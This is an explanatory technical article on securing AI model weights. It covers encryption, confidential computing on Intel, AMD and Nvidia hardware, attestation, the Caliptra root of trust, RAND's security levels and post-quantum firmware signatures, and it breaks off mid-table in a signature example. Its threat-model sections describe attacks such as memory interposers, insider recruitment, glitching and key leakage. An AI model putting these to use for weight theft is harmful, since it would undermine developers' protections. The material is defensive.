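# Hardware Roots of Trust and Post-Quantum Cryptography for Protecting AI Model Weights

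## What is protected, from whom, and the terms needed

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces, and they contain nearly all of the training's value. Anyone who has a copy, knows the model's architecture and can rent enough computers can run the model. Developers therefore try to keep the weights secret while using them continuously on machines that many people can reach and that other companies often own. They use security hardware inside processors, execution environments that encrypt a program's memory while the program runs, and public-key cryptography designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

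*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND that gave the field its usual security scale, explains the focus on weights. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model, without restrictions or monitoring. The theft also cannot be undone. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irretrievably, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

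### A terabyte behind 32 bytes

A model with one trillion parameters takes up one terabyte (10^12 bytes) if each parameter is stored in one byte, and two terabytes if each is stored in two. This size gives the weights some protection, because a terabyte leaving a network is hard to hide.

Symmetric encryption scrambles data with a secret key and unscrambles it with the same key. The standard method, AES-256, uses a 256-bit (32-byte) key, so an attacker trying to guess it would face 2^256 possibilities, a number with 78 digits. Once the developer has encrypted the weights, the file is unreadable to anyone without this key, called the weight key. The secret to protect is then the weight key, which is about 31 billion times smaller than the file.

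The appeal of encrypting the weights is that the key is small enough to keep inside a well-guarded chip, but its small size also means it can leak quickly. Attackers can read secrets through a side channel, meaning traces of the computation in power use, timing or radiation. At 1,000 bits per second, leaking a terabyte of weights would take about 250 years, while leaking the key would take a quarter of a second. RAND likewise notes that many experts think it infeasible to leak a full set of weights this way, but that an attacker can target the key that decrypts them.

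RAND's higher security levels call for hardware that caps how fast data can leave the weight store. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft that builds on RAND's scale, puts a physical bandwidth limit around every zone that holds weights. Such limits can stop a terabyte of weights from leaving, but they will let a 32-byte key through. They still help as long as every copy of the encrypted file stays behind them, because a key is useless without the file. If a forgotten backup is stored elsewhere, an attacker with the key could steal and decrypt it.

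### Cryptographic tools, and what a quantum computer does to them

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes. Changing one of a model's trillion weights gives an entirely different fingerprint, and for a secure hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner signs the hash of a file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the owner signed exactly that file. Key agreement lets two parties establish a symmetric key over a connection that others can read. They exchange public values, and each combines the other's value with a private one to compute the same secret. An eavesdropper who sees the whole exchange does not learn the secret. In a typical connection, signatures establish who is at each end, key agreement supplies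 a secret, and symmetric encryption then protects most of the data because it is much faster.

Most older signature and key-agreement schemes rely on RSA or elliptic curves. RSA is safe only while nobody can factor a very large number into its primes. Elliptic-curve methods depend on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem, which is to work out how many times a point on a curve was added to itself. In 1994 Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a large, error-corrected quantum computer solve both problems quickly. The computer's owner could calculate private keys from public ones and use them to forge signatures and recover agreed secrets. Longer keys would add little protection. Nobody has publicly shown a quantum computer large enough to run the attack.

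Quantum computers threaten symmetric encryption and hashes far less than they threaten RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. The general quantum attack on them is Lov Grover's 1996 search algorithm, which finds one item among N in roughly the square root of N steps. Against AES-256, it cuts the search from 2^256 steps to about 2^128, most of which must run one after another. That is still far out of reach. AES-128 drops to 2^64 steps in theory, so cautious designers prefer the longer key. The search for a file that matches a given 256-bit hash also falls to about 2^128 steps. The RSA or elliptic-curve exchange that carried the weight file's key is therefore more vulnerable than the encrypted file itself.

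An adversary can record that encrypted exchange today and decrypt it once a quantum computer exists, a practice called "harvest now, decrypt later". To recover the weights, the adversary may need only the few kilobytes in which a server received the weight key and one copy of the encrypted weight file. Whether the weights are worth stealing this way depends on how long they stay valuable. A ten-year-old model may interest nobody, but the same recordings can also contain customers' data and long-lived keys.

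Signatures do not have this backward exposure, because a forger needs a quantum computer while somebody still accepts the signature. Hardware may accept the same signatures for years, because the manufacturer fixes the key that checks a chip's firmware into the silicon. Post-quantum cryptography replaces the vulnerable algorithms with ML-KEM for key agreement and ML-DSA, SLH-DSA, LMS and XMSS for signatures. These run on ordinary computers and rest on problems for which nobody knows a comparable quantum shortcut.

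### What the hardware adds

Encrypting files and traffic does not protect model weights in use, because a processor normally has to compute on the unencrypted weights. Some cryptographic techniques can compute on encrypted data, but Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, calls them expensive and esoteric, and without them a cloud server needs the unencrypted data to do anything useful. The practical answer is confidential computing, which RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* defines as a set of technologies for protecting data in transit, at rest and in use.

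Its main component is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area meant to protect code and data from the rest of the machine and its administrator. Large models usually run in a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer with its own operating system that runs inside a TEE. Intel sells this as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP. Schneier describes this as separating roles, with a cloud provider running the chip, a processor vendor securing it, and the customer controlling the data. The customer then depends on Intel or AMD for secrecy, and much less on the cloud provider.

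The root of trust is a small piece of hardware and unchangeable code whose correctness everything else relies on. From there, the device starts through secure boot, which runs each piece of code only if its signature is valid. The device also takes a measurement, a hash of the code or configuration it loads. In attestation, the hardware signs a report of what it is and the measurements of what it has loaded, using an attestation key that should never leave the chip, and sends the report to a key release service. The service compares the report with a list of approved configurations and releases the weight key only if they match.

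Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, sort what such systems can offer into the three standard properties of computer security: confidentiality, integrity (nobody has tampered with the data or the computation) and availability. TEEs aim to provide confidentiality and integrity. Allen and colleagues add the condition that the program must be correctly constructed. A valid attestation report proves only that the machine is running a particular program, which may still contain a vulnerability.

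### The path of a weight file

Nvidia publishes few details of how its accelerators protect data, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the system on an H100 GPU by instrumenting its open drivers, intercepting calls from the closed software and reading Nvidia's patents. This account and the general design of confidential virtual machines together show, in some detail, the path a weight file takes.

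The file starts on a storage server, encrypted under the weight key, and stays encrypted as it crosses the data-centre network. After a confidential virtual machine passes attestation, it receives the weight key and decrypts the file. The weights are now unencrypted inside the processor. Whenever they leave the processor package for the memory modules, an AES engine in the memory controller encrypts them again under a temporary key unique to that virtual machine, so someone reading the modules sees only ciphertext. This second layer of encryption is invisible to software in the virtual machine.

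The GPU cannot read that private memory, so the virtual machine encrypts the weights again, with a session key it shares with the GPU, and places them in a staging buffer in unprotected memory. The GPU fetches them over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its plug-in devices. A copy engine on the GPU decrypts the data, checks that nobody has altered it and writes it to a protected region of HBM, the high-bandwidth memory inside the accelerator's package.

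The encryption ends at the GPU's memory. Gu and colleagues state that code and data must ultimately be in plaintext there for the GPU to work on them. From there, the barriers are the physical package around the chip and the access controls inside it.

One accelerator seldom has enough memory to hold a large model. The test machine used by Gu and colleagues had eight H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, but a one-terabyte model would need at least 13 for the weights alone. Newer accelerators have more memory, so fewer are needed, but a model of this size must still be split. Weights, or results computed from them, then travel between accelerators over additional links, each of which needs its own protection. Gu and colleagues could not test this protection because their platform did not support confidential computing across several GPUs.

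Thiergart and colleagues propose a design in which data arrives encrypted from its origin, only the accelerator decrypts it, and the accelerator encrypts it again before sending anything to the host. The main processor would never hold unencrypted weights, so breaking its TEE would no longer expose them.

### Four adversaries

Where an attacker stands in relation to the machine matters as much as skill or money.

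The most distant attacker controls the host remotely and never enters the building. Gu and colleagues assume this attacker controls the boot firmware, the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) and the attached devices. The attacker can read the host's memory, watch traffic to the GPU, load old or tampered firmware, and move a GPU from one virtual machine to another. Confidential computing exists mainly to stop this attacker, who may be the cloud provider's own administrator.

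A visitor who gets a few minutes alone with the server can plug in a device and leave. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable with a hidden chip that gives full remote control of a computer. It also describes cold-boot attacks, in which someone freezes the memory with liquid nitrogen so that its contents survive a restart. A more relevant threat here is the interposer, a circuit board that a visitor can fit between the processor and a memory module to observe or alter the data passing through. In the news account that Schneier quotes, the TEE.fail attack of 2025 takes three minutes with such a board, but the attacker must also have compromised the operating system's kernel. The visitor therefore often works with a remote attacker, or is the same person acting at a different time.

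The keeper is an attacker who has the machine for weeks or permanently, as its owner, its thief or the authority that seized it. A keeper loses almost nothing when an attempt fails. They can record memory traffic for as long as necessary, and they have time to try glitching, which means disturbing a chip's clock or voltage to make it skip an instruction. A keeper who extracts the attestation key from a single machine can use it to sign convincing reports for a computer with no protection at all.

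The last type of adversary has a chip laboratory and can open the package. RAND's list of methods includes drilling, acid, electromagnetic probing and lasers aimed at single transistors. Gu and colleagues think such work on a modern GPU would be technically challenging, because of its many layers and dense wiring, and likely to destroy the silicon. RAND judges attacks on physical hardware security difficult but within the reach of skilled states. The two views are compatible, because a laboratory that would probably destroy the chips in a single stolen server may still succeed if it has many servers to practice on.

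Attackers can gain these positions by ordinary means. Insiders are the most obvious route, and the experts RAND consulted largely agreed that they are a significant risk. A recruiter does not have to reveal who is behind the request. RAND describes how an intelligence service can tailor its story to an employee's convictions, for example by telling someone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly about a scheme to slow it down. The supply chain is another route, since a server can arrive with the extra board already inside. The best-known precedent is Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines that the CIA and German intelligence secretly bought. Its products gave them access to the secrets of dozens of countries over decades. Burglary also works. RAND cites a Chicago data facility that robbers entered four times in two years.

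Governments can take over data centres openly. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. RAND's estimates mostly assume a foreign state working in secret, and the report warns that organisations will have a much harder time in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating domestically. If a developer runs its model in someone else's data centre or installs it on a customer's premises, the host has physical control of the hardware from the first day, without any crime or coercion.

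None of the hardware in this field hinders a customer who queries a model through its normal interface and trains an imitation on the answers. RAND counts this as a way of stealing a model, and defenders have to counter it with query limits and monitoring.

### What the vendors say they cover

Intel and AMD both clarified their positions on 28 October 2025, when TEE.fail became public. In its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel acknowledged that researchers had used a passive interposer on its recent server platforms to build a dictionary from encrypted to plain values. Intel said the work did not change its earlier statement that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

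The fullest published account of Nvidia's threat model is by Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University. They describe it as including attackers who tamper with traffic between the processor and GPU, flash the GPU's firmware, detach and reattach GPUs, or remove them from the machine. It excludes attackers who open the package to probe the wiring or the HBM. It also excludes availability, because whoever controls the host can always shut the service down.

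| Adversary | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP | Nvidia H100, after Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control of the host | Covered | Covered, including firmware flashing and moving GPUs between virtual machines |
| Brief visit | Interposers on the memory bus excluded | Tampering with the processor–GPU link and detaching GPUs covered |
| Keeps the machine | Interposers on the memory bus excluded | Link tampering covered; probing HBM excluded |
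| Chip laboratory | Excluded | Excluded |

Nvidia's column appears to cover more attacks, but Nvidia's protection works only together with a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. The virtual machine holds the session keys and handles the weights before the GPU gets them, and Gu and colleagues conclude that any compromise of it effectively undermines the GPU's protection as well. The system as a whole is therefore limited to the narrower protection, and an interposer on the processor's memory could defeat a link that Nvidia's design does defend against tampering.

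Schneier objects to excluding physical attacks. He argues that an enclave meant to keep the cloud provider out should withstand physical access, since the provider controls the building. Rob Stubbs, a reader of his blog, replied that TEEs are mainly useful for stopping malicious code on the same machine and attesting what runs there, and that resisting every physical threat would require the anti-tamper mechanisms of dedicated security modules. Stubbs has a point about the engineering, but a customer who has heard only that the provider "cannot see" the data would still be right to feel misled, because neither Intel nor AMD promises that if the provider is willing to open the server case.

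### RAND's security levels and what others have built on them

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 ways of stealing weights in nine categories. It rated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the best-resourced states, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each class has a matching security level. RAND introduces a countermeasure at the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack it addresses.

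| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Devices with a root of trust; encryption of weights where possible |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | All encryption keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Restricted interfaces to the weights; two independent security layers |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Confidential computing; limits on output rate in hardware; four layers |
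| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | Fully isolated network; formal verification of key hardware; eight layers |

RAND says systems at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart their attackers, but that one could only "plausibly" claim this for SL5, a level it wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet reach. The experts agreed closely on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some held that the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others held that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They agreed overwhelmingly on two points, one of which was that confidential computing was a major improvement within reach, though RAND considered it not ready for production in mid-2024.

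RAND's scale ranks attackers by their resources, not by their physical access to the hardware. A disgruntled technician is an SL3 attacker but may also have a few minutes alongside the server, and Intel and AMD don't promise protection against even that much physical access. An organisation that meets SL4's confidential computing requirement still needs the guards, the searches and the ban on devices near the machines that RAND lists with it.

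Nevo later reused the catalogue of attacks in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* to argue for a rapid push to the top level. RAND has also studied how government and industry could enforce such standards, using the nuclear, chemical and health-care sectors as models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) applies the framework to the know-how behind the models, with 44 attack vectors and five levels of its own. Know-how is harder to protect than weights because a short conversation can reveal it and there is no single file to encrypt.

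The most concrete successor is the SL5 Task Force, which engineers and security strategists founded in March 2025. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, says the group aims to give American AI laboratories the option of reaching SL5, and acknowledges that current best practice falls short of it. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues came out of this effort in March 2026. It describes the adversary as an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft requires tamper protection for an accelerator's computing cores and memory, where the weights are unencrypted and which the vendors' commitments do not cover. Thiergart and colleagues expect such hardware features to take years to develop, and they urge AI companies to press chip makers for them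 while the next architectures are still being designed.

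## Starting the hardware from code that can be trusted

Firmware, the low-level software that starts a device, sets up most of the protections along the weight file's path. It turns on memory encryption, closes the ports that engineers use for testing, and signs attestation reports. But it is stored in flash memory or comes with a driver, so an attacker who controls the host can replace it. The hardware must therefore establish which firmware it is running before anyone sends it a weight key.

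### From the first instruction to the handover

When a chip gets power, it runs a boot ROM, a small program that the manufacturer builds into the circuit. Nobody can change this code later, which makes it a safe place to start but also means a bug in it lasts as long as the chip. So designers keep the ROM short and put any code that may need fixing into firmware.

The ROM has to verify the manufacturer's signature without relying on anything an attacker could have altered, so it uses fuses, which are storage cells on the chip that can change from 0 to 1 but never back. Fuse space is scarce, and a public key for ML-DSA-87, the strongest version of ML-DSA, takes up 2,592 bytes. The factory therefore burns only a 48-byte hash of the key into the fuses, and the full key is included in the firmware file. If an attacker puts a different key in the file, its hash won't match the one in the fuses.

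The CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification, from a consortium for open hardware, describes a root of trust that chip makers can build into their products. Its ROM starts firmware in roughly this order:

1. It hashes the list of manufacturer keys in the firmware file and compares the result with the hash in the fuses. If they differ, the boot stops.
2. It checks that the keys used for this release are on the list and that no fuse marks them as revoked.
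3. It verifies the signatures on the file's header. The header contains a hash of the table of contents, which contains the hash of each program in the file, so signing the header covers everything.
4. It hashes each program and compares the result with the table.
5. It compares the firmware's security version number with the minimum in the fuses.
6. It records the measurement of the first program, called the first mutable code, and hands control to it.

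The first mutable code then starts the runtime firmware, which stays active while the machine works. On the rest of the chip, each program likewise checks and measures the next one before running it.

These checks prove only that the firmware came from someone who holds the signing key. The firmware can still have bugs, and a thief who gets the key can sign firmware that passes. Caliptra's list has room for four elliptic-curve keys, so a manufacturer can retire a stolen one and switch to the next, but each chip keeps accepting the thief's firmware until someone burns its revocation fuse for that key. An attacker with physical access can also try to glitch the processor so that it skips a comparison. To defend against this, Caliptra makes critical decisions more than once and monitors the chip's operating conditions.

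### Refusing code and recording it

Protecting weights requires both secure boot and measured boot. Secure boot stops unapproved code from running, but it does not show a remote party which of several approved versions a machine is running. A machine with secure boot alone could not prove that it had moved off an old version with a known flaw. Measured boot provides that evidence by recording each program's measurement before the program runs, but it does not block anything. With measured boot alone, malicious firmware would still run, although a key release service could detect the unfamiliar measurement and withhold the weight key.

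The record has to survive whatever code runs later. Caliptra keeps it in 32 registers whose contents firmware cannot freely overwrite. Firmware can only extend a register, which means hashing its old value together with a new measurement:

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. The result depends on every measurement so far and on their order.

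Data centres update firmware without restarting machines. Suppose one server starts with version A, moves to a flawed version B and then to a repaired version C, while another goes directly from A to C. A record of only the first and current versions would be identical for both. Caliptra therefore keeps a cumulative register as well as a current one, and the cumulative values differ. An inspector can check a server's update log by repeating the hashing and comparing the result with the cumulative register. The log doesn't need to be protected, because a false one would give a different value. Version B could have tampered with other measurements in ordinary memory, but it could not have removed the evidence that it ran from the cumulative register.

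The record is less reliable for the rest of the chip. Caliptra's ROM measures Caliptra's own firmware directly, but in the simpler of its two modes, other processors measure their own code and send Caliptra the results. The specification's threat table includes a chip that sends falsified measurements but lists no countermeasure. The ROM can also hold only eight such measurements before Caliptra's firmware starts, and a chip that needs more must leave attestation off until the next full restart.

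### Deriving the device's identity from its code

A machine has to sign its measurements, but giving its firmware access to a permanent signing key would be risky. If one flawed firmware version leaked the key, anyone who obtained it could sign false reports even after the manufacturer had fixed the flaw. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a method standardised by the industry body Trusted Computing Group, avoids this by making the key depend on the code.

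The starting point is the unique device secret, a random number that differs on every chip. The hardware combines it with other inputs using HMAC, a hash function that takes a secret key and whose output does not reveal that key. The result is a new secret called the compound device identifier (CDI). Each layer of code uses its own CDI to make the next layer's:

CDI(next) = HMAC(CDI(current), measurement of the next layer)

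key pair(next) = KeyGen(CDI(next))

KeyGen is the ordinary procedure for making a private and a public key, here with the CDI as its source of randomness. As Google's *Open Profile for DICE* explains, the CDI takes the place of the device secret at every later step. Each layer also signs a certificate for the next layer's public key and includes the measurement in it. Caliptra has four main layers:

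| Key | What is added to the derivation | When the key changes |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's identity | Unique device secret | Never in normal use |
| Owner's identity | Random value that the owner burns into fuses | When the owner burns a new value |
| First mutable code | Hash of that code, debug state and owner's public key | When any of these changes |
| Runtime firmware | Hash of the runtime firmware | When an update changes that firmware |

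Suppose a server runs runtime firmware A, and S is the CDI of its first mutable code. The runtime's secret is HMAC(S, H(A)), and the key that signs attestation reports is derived from that secret. An attacker exploits a flaw in A to steal both the secret and the key. After the manufacturer releases version B and the server installs it, the first mutable code hashes B, computes HMAC(S, H(B)), and signs a new certificate that contains the hash of B. The result is a completely different secret and therefore a different attestation key.

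The attacker still has a working key, but its certificate contains the hash of A, so a key release service can reject it by removing A from its approved list. The attacker cannot compute B's key without S, which the first mutable code never passes to the runtime firmware. An attacker who obtains S, or the device secret from which it is derived, can compute the keys for every runtime version, including future ones.

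Changing keys can make sealed data unreadable. Sealing, which Google distinguishes from attestation, means encrypting data so that only the same device in the same state can decrypt it. A server that had sealed a weight key under firmware A could not open it after updating to B. The CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* ROM specification solves this with a ladder of storage keys, one for each security version number. A one-way function turns the key for version 6 into the key for version 5 and cannot be reversed. Updated firmware can therefore still open older data, but an attacker who reinstalls the old firmware cannot open anything sealed under a newer version number.

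### Nvidia's boot chain

Nvidia uses several small processors to start an H100. Gu and colleagues pieced together the order in which these processors start from a post by an Nvidia engineer and from the company's open drivers. Some boards have an external root of trust, a separate Microchip controller called the CEC1736, which starts first. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) inside the GPU starts next. The external controller and the FSP's own boot ROM both check the FSP's firmware, so an attacker who defeats the controller still has to get past the ROM.

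The FSP then helps start the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU's resources. The driver places two signed programs in ordinary system memory and sends the FSP the address of the first, along with its hash, public key and signature. The FSP copies that program and then verifies the copy, so an attacker who controls the host can't swap the program between the check and its use. The first program then copies the second into the GPU's memory, verifies it and starts it. The GSP starts SEC2, a security processor that Nvidia's patents describe as putting the GPU into its confidential mode and producing attestation reports.

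The H100 GPU derives its attestation key on the same principle as DICE, by combining a secret from its fuses with firmware measurements. A permanent device key signs the attestation key's certificate. New firmware should therefore result in a new attestation key and certificate under the same device identity.

Gu and colleagues could not observe how the GSP hands over to SEC2, because the handover happens inside the GPU. Their sources also differ on which processor sets up confidential mode and attestation. It is the FSP in a 2023 Nvidia talk but SEC2 in the patents. The researchers consider the difference unimportant for security, since both processors are inside the trusted boundary, but it matters for working out what a flaw in one of them would expose. The driver code suggests that the arrangement changed again with Blackwell, where SEC2 can start the GSP.

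### Caliptra

Caliptra is a design for a block that sits inside a larger chip and has its own processor, cryptographic circuits and key store. Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia founded the project in 2022. According to the Open Compute Project's *Cloud security integrating trust into every chip*, they did so because confidential computing requires each chip to prove that it is trustworthy, and existing roots of trust had inconsistent security properties.

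In passive mode, Caliptra starts alongside the chip's existing boot system. It recovers its device secret, derives its first keys and signals that it is ready. The chip then sends it the Caliptra firmware, which the ROM verifies, measures and runs. From then on Caliptra stores and signs measurements, but the chip maker's own code decides what else may run.

Subsystem mode, new in version 2.0, makes Caliptra the root of trust for the whole chip. A management controller on the circuit board sends Caliptra its firmware, then a signed list of approved programs, then firmware for a second processor that the chip maker can program. Caliptra writes the second processor's firmware into memory that the processor cannot yet access, and checks the firmware's hash against the list before letting it run. The CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK* assigns identity,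 secure boot, measurement and attestation to Caliptra's core, and recovery and integration with the rest of the chip to the second processor.

The roadmap in the CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* slides places version 2.0 in April 2025 and lists ML-DSA among its additions. CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced version 2.1 that October, which adds ML-KEM, through an updated post-quantum engine called Adams Bridge, and key management for self-encrypting drives. The complete subsystem has 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62% of them for cryptography and key storage, according to the Microsoft blog post *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025). The subsystem is tiny next to a modern accelerator, so silicon area is not a strong reason to leave it out.

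It is harder to tell which products contain Caliptra. Bryankel reports "broad adoption and steady momentum" but does not name a chip, and neither does the CHIPS Alliance's announcement. The CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* website lists further participants, including Marvell, ASPEED and Nuvoton, but a company can join or even help found the project without putting Caliptra in its accelerators. Buyers can ask the manufacturer for the model and release number, and for a sample certificate chain. Caliptra's certificates have recognisable names such as "Caliptra 1.0 IDevID", but such a name can be trusted only if the manufacturer signed the certificate.

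### Old firmware, open debug ports and new owners

Rollback means reinstalling old firmware that has a valid signature and a known flaw. The signature check cannot stop this, so the ROM also rejects firmware whose security version number is below the minimum in the fuses. The protection fails if nobody raises that minimum. If a server runs firmware with security version 7 but its fuses still require only 5, an attacker can install version 5 or 6. An inspector can spot the gap because the certificate for the first mutable code lists both the current version and the minimum.

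Manufacturers can also turn off rollback protection with another fuse, for example because a separate controller handles it. This setting is harder to inspect because the certificate includes it only in a hash with several other settings. The inspector has to compute the hash that the correct settings would give and compare it with the one in the certificate.

Debug ports let engineers pause a processor and read its internal state, which would expose every key in use. On a finished Caliptra chip in subsystem mode, the ROM issues a random challenge, and an engineer must return it with valid signatures from an authorised key before the port opens. According to the CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification*, Caliptra then replaces its secrets with publicly known dummy values, so the opened chip can no longer sign with its real identity. If the chip starts in this debug state, its certificate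 also carries a debug flag. Returning to normal requires a full restart.

A stolen debug key would still let an attacker examine the rest of the chip. A wiring or configuration mistake could be worse, because Caliptra relies on a signal from the surrounding chip to determine whether debugging is on. If the maker left another port open without passing on that signal, the certificate would show a locked device, and an inspector who relied on it would miss the problem.

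Caliptra's firmware needs signatures from both the manufacturer and the owner, so a cloud company can decide which approved releases its machines run. If the fuses hold a hash of the owner's key, the ROM accepts only that owner key. If they don't, the ROM takes the owner's key from the firmware file, so an attacker can sign genuine manufacturer firmware with their own key. The machine will start, but its certificate will contain the hash of an unfamiliar owner key. A buyer of used hardware can check the same certificate field to see whether the previous owner's key is still in force.

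An owner can also burn a random value into the fuses to create the owner's identity in the table above. This protects against someone who copied the device secret before delivery, because they cannot calculate the new key without the random value. The owner has to do this in a controlled setting, or a thief with the device secret could register a false identity during setup. The fuses have only two slots for these values, so a second-hand buyer may find both used. The new identity also has no revocation service of its own, and the specification recommends keeping a list of accepted certificates or revoking an authority higher up the chain.

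### Writing the secrets at the factory

All these keys depend on a process that takes a few minutes in a factory, in which the unique device secret is generated and burned into the fuses, and the manufacturer certifies the resulting public key. Anyone who copies the secret during this process can calculate the device's original identity and impersonate the device from anywhere.

Caliptra allows an outside machine to generate the secret, which exposes it to the factory's equipment. In subsystem mode, the chip can generate 512 random bits itself and write them to its fuses, so the secret never has to leave the chip. The fuses store the secret in scrambled form. The key that unscrambles it may be shared by a whole class of chips or unique to each one, and the specification describes the latter as preferable. It treats any secret shared by all chips as having little value, because an attacker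 can extract it unnoticed by taking one chip apart.

The chip then sends its public key to the manufacturer's certificate authority to request a certificate. In version 1.0, an attacker on the production line could substitute a request for their own key and receive a genuine certificate for a fake device. Version 2.0 adds a check that the request has not changed, but the specification still does not cover factory security.

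An inspector can catch some of these failures by searching the manufacturer's records. For example, if a factory writes the same secret into two chips, both will have the same public key. A copied secret would not show up in those records. The impostor's certificates are mathematically indistinguishable from the real device's, and the manufacturer's certificate does not expire until the year 9999. The inspector would have to rely on evidence from outside the cryptography, such as one identity appearing in two places at once.

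### Open and proprietary designs

Bryankel argues that publishing the design lets outsiders check its security claims, and that sharing a common block lets companies concentrate on hardening one implementation. Some evidence suggests that outside review works. NCC Group (2023), a security consultancy, examined Caliptra's ROM, first mutable code and runtime firmware, and reported that the Caliptra team had correctly fixed every issue it found by 13 October 2023. Finding flaws before production is especially useful for a ROM because nobody can patch it afterwards.

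Caliptra's specifications are open but can still be confusing. The 2.1 specification includes a note that its fuse map needs updating for version 2.0. It also assigns code 1 to firmware signed with elliptic curves and LMS, while the 2.0 ROM specification uses that code for elliptic curves and ML-DSA. Caliptra's source code is also open, so an engineer should check it as well as the documents.

One argument for a proprietary design is that a single company can make the decisions. Nvidia controls the processors, firmware and drivers, so it can move security functions between them from one generation to the next, and it delivered the first commercial confidential GPU without making customers rewrite their applications. By contrast, three of Caliptra's four founding companies have to agree on major technical decisions. Another argument is that secrecy makes attackers spend time on reverse engineering,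 but this is a weak defence against the patient, well-funded adversaries described in the previous section. Gu and colleagues reconstructed much of the system without Nvidia's help.

Secrecy also hinders defenders. When Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's control registers from the host, confidential mode hid almost all of them, but 1,042 still returned values. Nvidia does not publicly document these registers, so the researchers could not tell whether the exposure was harmless and asked Nvidia to explain it.

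The case for openness is stronger for the boot block, because its job is much the same on every chip and its security should not depend on keeping the code secret. However, one serious flaw in a shared design could affect many manufacturers at once, and buyers cannot easily confirm that the silicon they receive matches the published files. Caliptra's threat model covers glitching and power measurements from outside the package, but the project leaves the physical countermeasures to each chip maker. Two chips with identical Caliptra code could therefore differ greatly in how well they resist physical attacks, and a buyer would need test results for the finished chips to compare them.

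## Choosing post-quantum signatures for firmware and model files

The boot ROM's signature check needs post-quantum cryptography most urgently, because the manufacturer cannot change the ROM after making the chip. Suppose a manufacturer designs an accelerator in 2026 whose ROM accepts only elliptic-curve signatures, and customers keep the last units running until 2037. If somebody builds a large quantum computer in 2034, they can forge the manufacturer's signature, and every chip of that design still in service will accept their firmware. Using the revocation fuses would not help, because the spare keys on the manufacturer's list are elliptic-curve keys too.

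A key release service could still reject the forged firmware because its measurement is unfamiliar. But if the chip signs its attestation reports with an elliptic-curve key, the same attacker can forge the report too. The signatures on reports, and on the certificates behind them, therefore have to move to post-quantum algorithms in the same generation of chips as the firmware signatures.

Many other signatures can wait a little longer, because systems such as web servers can switch schemes with a software update. *Recommendation for Stateful Hash-Based Signature Schemes*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) by Cooper, Apon and colleagues (2020), advises using LMS and XMSS where makers may have no practical way to change the code that checks firmware updates, as with a boot ROM. Some of these devices will run for decades and need updates throughout. The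 recommendation came four years before NIST's other post-quantum signatures were ready.

### How large a machine a forger needs

The estimated size of the quantum computer required has fallen quickly. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated that factoring a 2048-bit RSA number would take 20 million physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) and eight hours. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to under one million qubits running for less than a week. Elliptic-curve keys are shorter, and a smaller machine could break them. A Google team estimated in March 2026 that fewer than 500,000 qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in minutes. The team studied Bitcoin's curve, which has the same key size as P-256, the curve used in many internet certificates.

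These calculations assume that about one operation in a thousand fails and that error correction works at a scale nobody has publicly demonstrated, and they don't show when an attack will become possible. But most of the drop in the estimates came from better algorithms and error correction, which can improve suddenly, so a chip maker who watches only qubit counts could be caught unprepared. Caliptra's elliptic-curve signatures use the larger P-384 curve, which would take a bigger quantum computer to break but gives no lasting protection.

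### A signature that works once

The security of LMS and XMSS depends only on the strength of a hash function. Both build on a signature that is safe to use only once. In a toy version, the hash function H outputs a digest of four digits, each from 0 to 3. The signer picks six random secrets, x1 to x6, and hashes each three times in a row. The six results, H³(x1) to H³(x6), are the public key.

Suppose the firmware's digest is 2031 in base 4. For each digit, the signer reveals the value that the digit's own hash chain reaches after that many hashes. The two remaining chains sign a checksum. To compute it, the signer subtracts each digit from 3 and adds the results, which gives 1 + 3 + 0 + 2 = 6, or 12 in base 4.

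| Chain | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (checksum) | 6 (checksum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
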